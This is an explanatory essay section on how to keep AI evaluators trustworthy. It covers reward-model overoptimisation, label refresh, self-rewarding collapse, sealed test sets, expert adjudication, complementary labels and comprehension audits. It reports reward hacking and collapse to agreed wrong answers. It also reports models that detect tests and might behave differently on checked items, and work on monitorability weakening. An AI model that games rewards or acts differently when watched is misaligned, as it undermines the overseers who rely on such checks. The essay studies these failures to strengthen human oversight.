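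Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a / (2b), where the true reward is a² / (4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the true reward is b · e^(a/b − 1). Beyond the peak, the evaluator's score can keep rising while the true reward falls.

The KL divergence of best-of-n selection is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the first curve is easy to work through. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 147 drafts:

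| Drafts per question (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

The company would get better drafts by choosing from 16 than from 10,000, even though the evaluator would score the winners from the larger group higher.

The pattern also appears in systems without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a model directly on people's choices. The paper used GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality.

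### Measuring "recent" in optimisation

Neither formula depends on time. A company could check its evaluator on Monday, train the assistant hard and be past the peak by Wednesday. It could also leave the assistant alone for a month, and d would not change. The validity period of an evaluator used for training therefore needs a limit on optimisation as well as the calendar limit calculated earlier. For example, a pass might last one month or until d has grown by 1 since the last human check, whichever comes first.

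The company doesn't know a or b, so it would have to find its own limit. It could do a pilot run, save the assistant at several distances, and have people compare the versions without knowing which is which. If their preference stops rising at d = 4, the next human check should come well before that distance. Each training method needs its own limit, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further in KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation. In their runs without a penalty on divergence, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. Since d is then roughly proportional to the number of steps, the company can use a step count in place of d within one set-up.

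Buying more labels at the start extends the limit only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), reward models learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter model. The highest true reward each reward model could deliver grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the paper's theory, the useful KL divergence grows with the logarithm itself, so ten times as many labels add at most about 2.3 to it, whether the company starts with 1,000 labels or 100,000.

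Reward models also need a minimum amount of training data. Gao and colleagues found that those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Their models were small and are now old, but the company's 300 marks are still better suited to testing an evaluator than to training a reward model.

### Adding human labels during training

The company can instead spread its labels over the training run. Gao and colleagues worked out what this should achieve if people label new answers and a new reward model replaces the old one k times at equal distances. Each round covers a distance of d/k, and adding up the rounds gives

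R = d(a − b log d + b log k).

Refreshing therefore adds b × d × log k to true reward. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, true reward under a single reward model peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.7, then falls to 0.85 if training continues to d = 5.4. If the company replaces the reward model halfway through that training, the formula gives a true reward of 2.72.

That is probably optimistic. It assumes that a and b stay the same in each round and that the distances add up, and it fails for very short rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test it. Refreshing also does not reduce ordinary noise in the evaluator's scores, which they associate with the parameter a.

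Bai and colleagues had already tried it with real people. For about five weeks they updated their models roughly weekly, and crowd workers compared answers from the latest versions. This added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons to the 96,000 they already had. To separate the effect of newer data from the effect of more data, they then trained two assistants on equal amounts. One learned from about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's answers, and the other from about 15,000 comparisons from each of three stages, including the latest. Crowd workers clearly preferred the second assistant.

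The refreshed reward model was still less accurate on newer answers. It predicted people's choices correctly 74% of the time for answers from the original model, 70% for the intermediate stage and 67% for the latest. Part of the drop has a harmless cause, because two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. A company that tested its evaluator only on the original answers would still overstate its current accuracy by 7 points.

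A newer experiment suggests that labels gathered during training can improve a model far more than labels gathered beforehand. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and its reward model after every 64 labels, each a choice between answers. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the model did as well as one trained on 200,000 labels for answers from the starting model. The Google DeepMind team extrapolates a thousandfold saving in labels once a million have been gathered.

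Freshness accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The method also collected choices between the pairs of answers where the reward model's predictions were most uncertain, and it needed a change to the training rule because earlier versions suddenly got worse. A reward model trained on human feedback simulated the people making these choices and also judged the final results. If the trained model had learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes, the test would have counted that as an improvement.

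Old labels can remain useful if the answers they cover still resemble what the model writes. *Humanline* (2025) changed the training objective so that some data gathered in advance worked as well as data from the current model, but the quarter of the data that the starting model was least likely to write gave significantly worse results. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) periodically retrained the reward model on old labels, giving more weight to answers that the current model was likely to produce. This improved summaries and chatbot answers without new human labelling. But reweighting cannot help if the model writes a kind of answer that nobody has labelled.

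People's preferences change too. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a method that gives older preferences exponentially less weight. In experiments where preferences drifted, this method kept working while a standard training method got worse.

### Models that reward themselves

Some researchers have removed human labels from the training loop. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded it for every answer that matched the most common one. This can work because a model's most common answer is right more often than a single attempt.

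On two sets of problems, the method improved the model about as much as training on the correct answers did. On a third, harder set, accuracy on separate tests peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75% of what training on correct answers eventually reached, and then collapsed. The model had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem, which made its answers agree perfectly. Its reward and its KL divergence from the starting model both jumped just as its accuracy fell, so a sudden jump in KL is a useful automatic trigger for a human check. Shafayat and colleagues recommend using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop, so even this method depends on some outside labels.

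*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) explains mathematically why training that rewards agreement tends to lock in the most common answer. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time. Rewarding agreement pushes the wrong answer towards 100%. Developers can add exploration, meaning extra terms that keep the answers varied. But the paper proves that exploration which treats all answers alike never changes which answers are more common than others. The model may still give the right answer sometimes, so that a person or another checker can find it, but this kind of exploration cannot make it overtake a more common wrong answer.

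In the simplest model, which has ten possible answers, preventing collapse takes nearly three times as much exploration once one answer has half the probability as it does when all ten are equally likely, so acting early is much easier. In a test on a real model with 500 mathematics problems, a bonus for rare answers kept more correct answers among the samples but made a single attempt less likely to be right.

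Self-rewarding can still produce real gains. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for models that repeatedly judge and train themselves, and shows that the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that self-rewarding often collapses in practice, but that training becomes stable if the reward comes from a source separate from the current model. However, a company cannot tell from the model's own rewards whether its run is stable, because the reward went up in the run that collapsed.

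### What model collapse does and does not add

Model collapse is a related problem in which models learn from text written by earlier models and get worse with each generation. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence. In one experiment, researchers repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on text written by the previous generation. Runs that kept 10% of the original data ended with lower perplexity than runs that kept none, meaning they predicted real text better.

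Critics of the more alarming predictions reply that developers rarely throw away old data. If each generation learns from all the human and AI text accumulated so far, its error can stay within a limit. Li and colleagues add that models can still get worse if each generation sees only a fixed-size selection from the growing dataset. A mismatch between AI-written and real data can also leave a permanent error, at least in the simple regression models that researchers have studied.

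The 10% figure does not apply to evaluation. An old page of human text is still a good example of human writing, but the company can learn little from a human verdict on a January draft about a kind of draft that the assistant first wrote in June. Even if the company keeps every label it has collected, it could still have none for the newest drafts.

Accumulation also does not correct existing mistakes. If the evaluator wrongly accepts 300 drafts a month and the company adds them all to its training data, the old human-approved drafts only dilute them. The accumulation experiments are a good reason to keep human-approved examples in the assistant's training data, but they did not measure whether an evaluator still agreed with people. The reward experiments are therefore much better evidence for a gate.

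### Which labels may train the evaluator

Human labels used to improve an evaluator cannot also be used to test it. Bai and colleagues showed why by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained assistants against one reward model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed until the assistant had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores.

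*SAGA* (2026) builds a similar alarm into training for grammar in Nordic languages. The developers use one grammar parser to compute the reward and keep a second, trained on other data, out of the reward. If the share of sentences the first parser accepts exceeds the second parser's quality score by more than 0.20, they flag the model for gaming the reward.

Such an alarm takes little enough compute to run all the time, but two AI evaluators can share a weakness, as happened with the misleading refusals. Bai and colleagues warn of the same problem with their two halves. So the labels used to decide whether the gate opens should come from people who have marked the newest assistant's drafts.

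Labels used to choose between versions of the evaluator also can't give a fair estimate of the chosen version's accuracy. Suppose the company tests ten versions on 100 drafts each, and all ten are really 80% accurate. If their results vary independently, the best will score about 86% on average. The company would choose that version and overestimate its accuracy by about six percentage points.

In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) used separate data for the three uses when they updated an AI evaluator of code changes at Meta. The old evaluator was out of date because the AI agent that wrote the changes had changed. They used 125 changes to rewrite the evaluator's prompt, 27 to choose the best version and 17 from the current workflow to test it. On those 17, chance-corrected agreement with the labels rose from 0.16 to 0.51, but with so few changes, the true gain could be anywhere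 from nothing to 0.74. The old evaluator was still better on 16 older changes, so a test on old work would have favoured the wrong version. The labels recorded whether developers had merged or abandoned each change, which sometimes depends on things other than its quality.

The company could have graders mark 600 drafts from the newest assistant and divide them like this:

| Drafts | Use | How to choose them |
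|---|---|---|
| 200 | Train or correct the evaluator | Any way that helps, such as the drafts it is least sure about |
| 100 | Choose between versions and decide when to stop training | At random |
| 300 | Decide whether the evaluator passes | At random, and sealed until the final version is ready |

Staff should draw the sealed drafts before picking out the doubtful ones, because the drafts left after that selection would be unrepresentative. They should also keep drafts that answer the same question in the same group, so that near-copies of the test drafts do not end up in training. Once the company has made its decision, the sealed drafts can join the training data, provided that the next test uses new ones. Testing on the old drafts again would hide problems, as leaked anchors do.

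If training continues after the pass, the assistant's drafts become less like those that people marked, and that training counts towards the optimisation limit again. At the next check, the graders need new drafts from the latest version of the assistant, even if hundreds of sealed drafts remain from the previous round.

Sealing the labels does not protect against mistakes that the graders make in all three groups. Gao and colleagues note that people sometimes choose answers that only appear to be what they want. If the graders accept fluent drafts that misstate an insurance exclusion, the evaluator learns to accept them, the assistant learns to write them, and checking against the sealed labels reveals no problem.

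## When people cannot reliably judge the work

When the company's graders all misread an insurance exclusion, somebody who knows the policy can usually correct them. In theoretical physics or AI research, there may be nobody who knows the right answer when the AI gives it. The case for a human baseline as a protection against drift rests on four premises:

1. People judge the sampled items correctly.
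2. The sampled items represent the rest of the work.
3. The evaluator behaves on the sampled items as it does on everything else.
4. The evaluator, the work and the human standard change more slowly than people check them.

If all four hold, the error rate people measure on the sample is close to the error rate on all the work and stays close until the next check. The evaluator can still pass with 99% agreement if one of the four is false.

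### When the answer key is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. The team phrased the questions to have numerical answers, so no AI evaluator had to decide whether two formulas were equivalent. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex software, solved 49.

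The team initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but then went back to the specialists and found subtle errors in their solutions. In each case, the corrected solution matched Astra's answer. Each agent attempted the set only once, so another run might not give exactly 49. But the specialists made more mistakes than Astra, even though they had written the problems themselves and in their own fields.

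*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists reviewed questions in their own subfields from six published benchmarks. Of the 308 errors traced, 194 came from the question or its reference answer, 95 from the grading and only 19 from the model. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key wrote the same quantity as √6P/18. After the corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47% to 79%, although the new figure covers only the 116 of 202 questions kept after the review.

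Both teams could more easily find correct answers marked wrong than wrong answers marked right. On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt. If the model gave the same wrong answer as the answer key, that answer counted as correct and nobody reviewed it.

Mistakes in the human marks also limit how well an accurate AI evaluator can score. If people are right on 95% of yes-or-no items, a perfect evaluator agrees with them on 95%. It would fail a pass mark of 96%, while an evaluator that copied every human mistake would score 100%. A company that keeps raising its pass mark could end up choosing evaluators that repeat human mistakes.

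### Finding out who was right

One remedy is adjudication, in which a panel reviews the evidence and decides between conflicting verdicts. Ansari and colleagues' reviewers asked whether the question had a definite answer and whether the key was right before judging the model's answer. This order is useful for any baseline because it keeps a faulty question from counting against the AI.

Suppose graders and an AI evaluator each judge 200 difficult items and disagree on 20. A panel spends an afternoon on each of the 20 and sides with the AI on 14. To limit confirmation bias, nobody tells the panel which verdict was the AI's. The panel also reviews a random 45 of the 180 items on which the graders and the AI agreed, and finds one that both got wrong. Since 45 is a quarter of 180, the estimate for all 180 is about four such errors.

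| What counts as correct | AI's accuracy | Graders' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The graders' marks | 90% | 100% by definition |
| The panel's decisions on the disagreements only | 97% | 93% |
| The panel's decisions, including the sample of agreed items | 95% | 91% |

The graders' marks made the AI look worse than it was, and reviewing only the disagreements made both look better than they were. The last row is estimated from one shared mistake in 45, so it could easily be a few points too high or too low. The AI's 4-point lead does not depend on that estimate, because a shared mistake lowers both figures equally.

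Adjudication works when people can recognise an error once somebody points it out. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes tasks where adjudication may fail because they lack clear criteria and human judgment about them is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding whether a collection of safety tests shows that a more capable model is safe to release. A panel of nineteenth-century physicists would probably have confirmed the existence of the luminiferous aether, a substance that supposedly carried light, because physicists at the time widely accepted it.

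Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute also expect AI mistakes to be harder to catch than human ones. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice, a form of the overoptimisation described earlier. Some of the remaining errors are ones a person would not think of. For instance, an AI agent writing a test for deceptive behaviour might give the file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

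For some work, a machine can replace the human grade. A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, so nobody has to trust a person or an AI to judge the steps. Chandra and colleagues cite OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which came with a formal proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians meant.

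Li and colleagues generalise this in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. When a machine can test every output against a specification, people can do almost no checking during operation and concentrate on whether the specification is right. Once a person has checked the policy's refund formula, the company could have a program confirm that each refund amount follows from it, but not that a reply answers the customer's question.

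Delayed outcomes are another substitute. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) includes observable consequences among the sources of feedback that do not require a human to grade each item. If a draft tells a customer that the insurance covers a broken suitcase, the company can later see whether the insurer paid. But if the claim takes 90 days to settle, the company cannot check January's evaluator until April, when a different version may be running. The company also learns nothing about the drafts that the evaluator rejected, because no customer acted on them.

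For some decisions, it is too dangerous to wait for mistakes to come to light. Bowkis and colleagues point out that physicists could correct their mistakes by testing and revising ideas over decades. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe, they may release it before anyone discovers the error.

### Work that is harder than anything in the sample

A human baseline naturally leaves out work that people cannot judge. Suppose an AI evaluator reviews 1,000 research calculations, experts can check only 700 of them, and the evaluator is right on 95% of those 700. Its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 66.5%, if it is wrong on all the others, to 96.5%, if it is right on all of them. Only evidence about the other 300 can narrow that range.

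The evidence is mixed on whether success on easier items carries over to harder ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) trained models on questions of one difficulty and tested them on others. Training on easy questions did not consistently improve performance on hard ones, and training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) also found that models trained on easier problems failed on harder ones, but in its experiments, models trained on the hardest problems could solve simple ones.

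These studies measured how well models solve problems, but an evaluator only has to judge solutions, which may be easier. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested judging more directly by training a language model on mathematics problems with rewards from an AI judge that never saw the answer key. Over the full training set, these rewards worked as well as rewards based on the key. They were less effective than the key when the researchers trained only on the 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly got wrong. A baseline drawn from the full set would not have shown this weakness.

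The best evidence for carry-over comes from *AdaPRA* (2026), in which an AI supervisor checks a data-science agent's work against written criteria. The researchers developed the criteria on easy tasks, which mostly involved tables of data. Supervision raised the agent's results by 6.5 percentage points on the easy tasks and by 6.3 on hard ones, which also involved images, sound and molecules. The gains were probably similar because the agent made many of the same mistakes on both. For example, it tested its predictions incorrectly in 32% of attempts at easy tasks and 57% at hard ones. Even so, when the supervisor could add its own criteria, it did so on 79% of the hard tasks and 51% of the easy ones.

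The evaluator's accuracy therefore seems most likely to carry over to work that people cannot judge when that work fails in familiar ways. The company can look for a trend by grouping items by how long experts needed to check them. If the evaluator is right on 98% of the items that took ten minutes, 94% of those that took an hour and 86% of those that took a day, the decline is a reason not to assume 95% for items that experts cannot judge at all.

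It can also pay for a few very thorough checks. Suppose panels spend a week on each of 30 calculations, drawn at random from the 300 that ordinary experts could not check, and find that the evaluator was right on 24. Its accuracy on the hard group is about 80%, and its overall accuracy is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 80%, or 90.5%. With 30 items, the margin of error on the 80% is 14 points. Because the hard group is 30% of the work, this adds only about 4 points of uncertainty either way to the overall figure, which previously had a range of 30 points.

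### Asking experts only what they can rule out

Some questions cross so many fields that even a panel may not find the answer. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use specialists to rule out answers in their own fields. A heart specialist may be sure that an illness is not a heart condition without knowing what it is.

Suppose an AI system diagnoses 400 difficult cases, choosing a heart, lung, kidney or nerve condition for each. Exactly one of the four is correct. For each case, a computer randomly picks one of four specialists and asks whether the patient has the condition in that specialist's field. A "yes" gives the correct diagnosis, while a "no" rules out one option. Yin and colleagues call this second kind of answer a complementary label.

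The AI's accuracy can be worked out from the "no" answers alone. Let A be its accuracy and K the number of options:

- If the AI is right, a specialist who answers correctly never rules out its diagnosis.
- If the AI is wrong, its diagnosis is one of K − 1 wrong options. The computer chose the specialist at random, so each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out. The chance that it is the AI's is 1 / (K − 1).

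The share of "no" cases in which the specialist rules out the AI's diagnosis is therefore

share ruled out = (1 − A) / (K − 1),

and rearranging gives

A = 1 − (K − 1) × share ruled out.

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many samples.

About a quarter of the 400 specialists will be asked about the true condition, so the hospital can expect roughly 100 "yes" answers and 300 "no" answers. Suppose 20 of the 300 "no" answers rule out the AI's diagnosis. With four options, a "no" answer catches only about one in three of the AI's errors, so the AI was wrong in about 60 of the 300 cases. Its estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × (20 / 300), or 80%.

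The price is a larger margin of error. With n "no" answers, the variance is

(A + K − 2)(1 − A) / n.

Here that is 2.8 × 0.2 / 300, or about 0.0019, which gives a margin of 8.5 points. If the hospital had the correct diagnosis for all 300 cases, the margin would be 4.5 points. It takes 1 + (K − 2) / A "no" answers, or 3.5 here, to match the precision of one correct diagnosis, so the 300 "no" answers are about as precise as 86 correct diagnoses. The 100 "yes" answers are full diagnoses. If the AI matched 83 of them, a weighted average of the two estimates is about 82%, with a margin of just under 6 points.

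Random assignment is less efficient than asking the specialist in whichever field the AI chose, whose answer alone would show whether the AI was right. But with random assignment, specialists can't infer the AI's diagnosis from being given the case, and the hospital can reuse their answers to test another AI system.

The method is sensitive to mistakes by the specialists. Suppose they wrongly say "no" in 5 of the 100 cases where they see the true condition, and the AI had diagnosed 4 of those 5 correctly. The "no" cases rise to 305, and the apparent errors rise from 20 to 24. The estimate falls to about 76%, because each false alarm also counts three times.

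Yin and colleagues tested the approach on finance and medical benchmarks. It needs a fixed list of options, only one of them right, and an expert for each option. Research papers and replies to customers have no such list. Where a list exists, though, the method adds to the sample the cases that an ordinary baseline leaves out.

### Items that look like a test

Even correct marks on representative items are of little use if the AI evaluator treats those items differently from other work. Models can often detect when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports this as part of a wider finding, from tests of unreleased models, that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A model that detects a test may not change its behaviour, but the tester cannot assume this.

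The best protection is to wait until the evaluator has judged the items before choosing which ones people will check. The company's script already draws its random sample this way, so the evaluator cannot tell from a draft whether people will check it.

Anchor sets and planted drafts lack this protection. If the evaluator re-scores the same 100 drafts first thing every morning, it could recognise them by their order and old dates. The company can scatter them through the day's work and update details such as dates and product names, as long as the changes do not affect the correct verdict. It can also check whether the evaluator rejects planted bad drafts more often than bad drafts in the random sample. If the rates are 95% and 80%, the planted drafts are either too easy or recognisable, and the company should rely on the lower figure.

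Even with random selection afterwards, an evaluator could behave well on everything people can judge and differently on the rest. No test on work people can judge would reveal this, which is another reason to spend money on a few thorough checks of the hardest work.

### When checking takes longer than the change

Expert checks are slow. A problem like those in *TheoPhysEval* can take a physicist up to a day to solve, so 300 of them could keep 15 physicists busy for about four working weeks. Astra worked through all 50 problems in the benchmark for about $116. By the time the physicists finished, the provider might have released another version, and a model still in training can change substantially within days.

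Li and colleagues offer a formula for a related question, how many steps an AI agent may take between checks. Let p be the chance that each step is correct, given that all the earlier ones were. The chance that L steps in a row are correct is at least p to the power L. If the user wants this chance to be no lower than a target t, the longest permissible run is

L = ln t / ln p, rounded down.

An agent with p = 0.95 needs a check after 13 steps if the target is 50%. If the target is 90%, even an agent with p = 0.99 needs one after 10 steps.

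The quality of the check matters as much as its timing. Li and colleagues consider a 100-step task checked every 13 steps, for eight checks in all. If each check repairs a faulty segment 99% of the time and leaves correct ones alone, the chance that any fault survives a check is at most 3.8%. If the repair rate falls to 80%, that limit rises to 56%. Frequent checks would therefore give little protection if the people making them often missed the fault.

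A change trigger deals with speed by making each new version wait for its check, at least when the company controls the change. Someone has to be willing to accept that delay under competitive pressure.

### Auditing whether people still understand the research

The pressure is greatest in AI research, where AI now does much of the work. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development as of August 2026. Here, "led" means that Claude completed most of a task while a person supervised and approved the result. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

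The evidence comes from public software projects at 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output nearly tripled. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64% on changes with visible signs of AI use and by 54% on other changes. Comment counts are only a rough measure of reviewers' attention, and private laboratories may differ.

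The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would work like this:

1. Auditors with expert knowledge learn how the laboratory works and follow its projects. They pick a piece of work to audit, such as an experiment or a change to a training method. They choose some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a lack of human review.
2. The auditors study the code, the results and the records of decisions without telling the people responsible.
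3. They then call a meeting at short notice, so that nobody has time to cram. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. Team members may use AI to find and display files but not to produce answers.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. For every important aspect, at least one person must have understood it when the team approved the work. Nobody has to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the field as a whole understands.
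5. After a failure, the laboratory pauses development of the work and any release that depends on it until the team has shown that it understands. Repeated failures cost the whole unit its right to release anything and force it to withdraw affected releases. Work also stops if the meeting does not take place in time, and it stays stopped during an appeal.

Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if one piece of work in ten would fail. If all 22 passed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 13%. Two auditors would work full time for three months, about 1,000 hours in total, and laboratory staff would spend about 150 hours. That is roughly 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit, not counting the time needed to train the auditors and give them access.

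Nobody has tried the method yet. Its proposers acknowledge that a pilot with no failures could mean either that staff understand their work or that the audit cannot detect when they don't. The laboratory could tell which is true by testing the audit on cases where it already knows the answer, as the company does with its graders. It could give a few capable researchers one day to study a project they had never worked on, then send them to the meeting as if the project were theirs. If they passed, the audit would be too easy.

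The auditors might also go easy on a laboratory that pays them or controls their access, and staff might take the blame for work that managers rushed. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors the laboratory does not choose, and no disciplinary action against people who fail.

An audit tests whether a team understands its work, not whether the work is correct. Under the proposed grading rules, an error of scientific judgment does not count as a failure, so a team could pass if it fully understands a flawed experiment. It could also fail despite a correct result if nobody can explain that result. Audits therefore cannot replace a human baseline, but they can show whether a laboratory still has people capable of producing one.

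### Whether a better judge needs a human standard

Li and colleagues argue that people can never be removed entirely from an AI system that serves human purposes. Part of their case is a short proof. Suppose two runs of a system leave identical records, but the system kept to its goal in only one. A monitor that reads only the record must judge both runs the same way, so it is wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record does not help. Similarly, nobody can tell whether a cited paper exists by reading only the article that cites it.

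The proof shows that a monitor sometimes needs outside information, but that information need not come from a person. For example, a program can search the literature to establish whether the paper exists. Li and colleagues accept this and expect people to automate many routine checks, but they think people or their institutions must keep the authority to set and revise the goal. That view follows largely from their choice to consider only systems that serve human purposes, and someone could share it and still want far fewer human checks.

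The case against human checks is that a weaker judge delays a better one or makes its decisions worse. In the example with the panel, the AI was right on 95% of items and the graders on 91%. Using the graders' verdict wherever the two differed would have lowered accuracy to 91%, and the graders would have been paid for the worse result. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, which found that where the AI was better than people, the two together typically did worse than the AI alone. Some developers already want to do without human inspection. Bodkin and colleagues mention a plan by Lu and colleagues to automate AI research fully, and a start-up called Recursive that relies on automated review, though both groups acknowledge that safety is an unsolved problem.

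This is a strong objection to letting people overrule a better AI item by item. It is weaker against a baseline, which uses human marks to find out whether the AI has changed. Suppose graders are right on a share h of yes-or-no items and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI's accuracy is A, the two agree on

A × h + (1 − A) × (1 − h)

of the items. When A falls by some amount, agreement falls by 2h − 1 times that amount. With h = 0.91, a drop in the AI's accuracy from 95% to 80% lowers agreement by about 12 points, from 87% to 75%. Two samples of 300 would reveal this clearly, since the margin on the difference is about 6 points.

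If the graders are right 60% of the time, the same drop lowers agreement by 3 points, and the company would need samples of about 2,000 to notice it. At 50%, the marks contain no information about the AI. Graders can therefore be worse than the AI and still detect its decline, but not if they are close to guessing or make the same mistakes as the AI.

The strength of either side's case also depends on the question. A proof or an experiment can overrule the human answer on whether a calculation is right, because that does not depend on anyone's preference. Whether a reply is too blunt for the company's customers does depend on what the company and its customers want. An AI may predict their preferences better than a hired grader does, but it is still predicting a human judgment.

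Research on AI safety is the hardest case, because people may judge it badly and cannot safely wait for the outcome. Bodkin and colleagues would require human oversight until developers can make a strong case that a system is safe without it. An AI evaluator could earn more authority by repeatedly proving right when it disagrees with experts, as Astra did in *TheoPhysEval*. But Astra's success was visible only because the physicists could find their own errors when they looked again.
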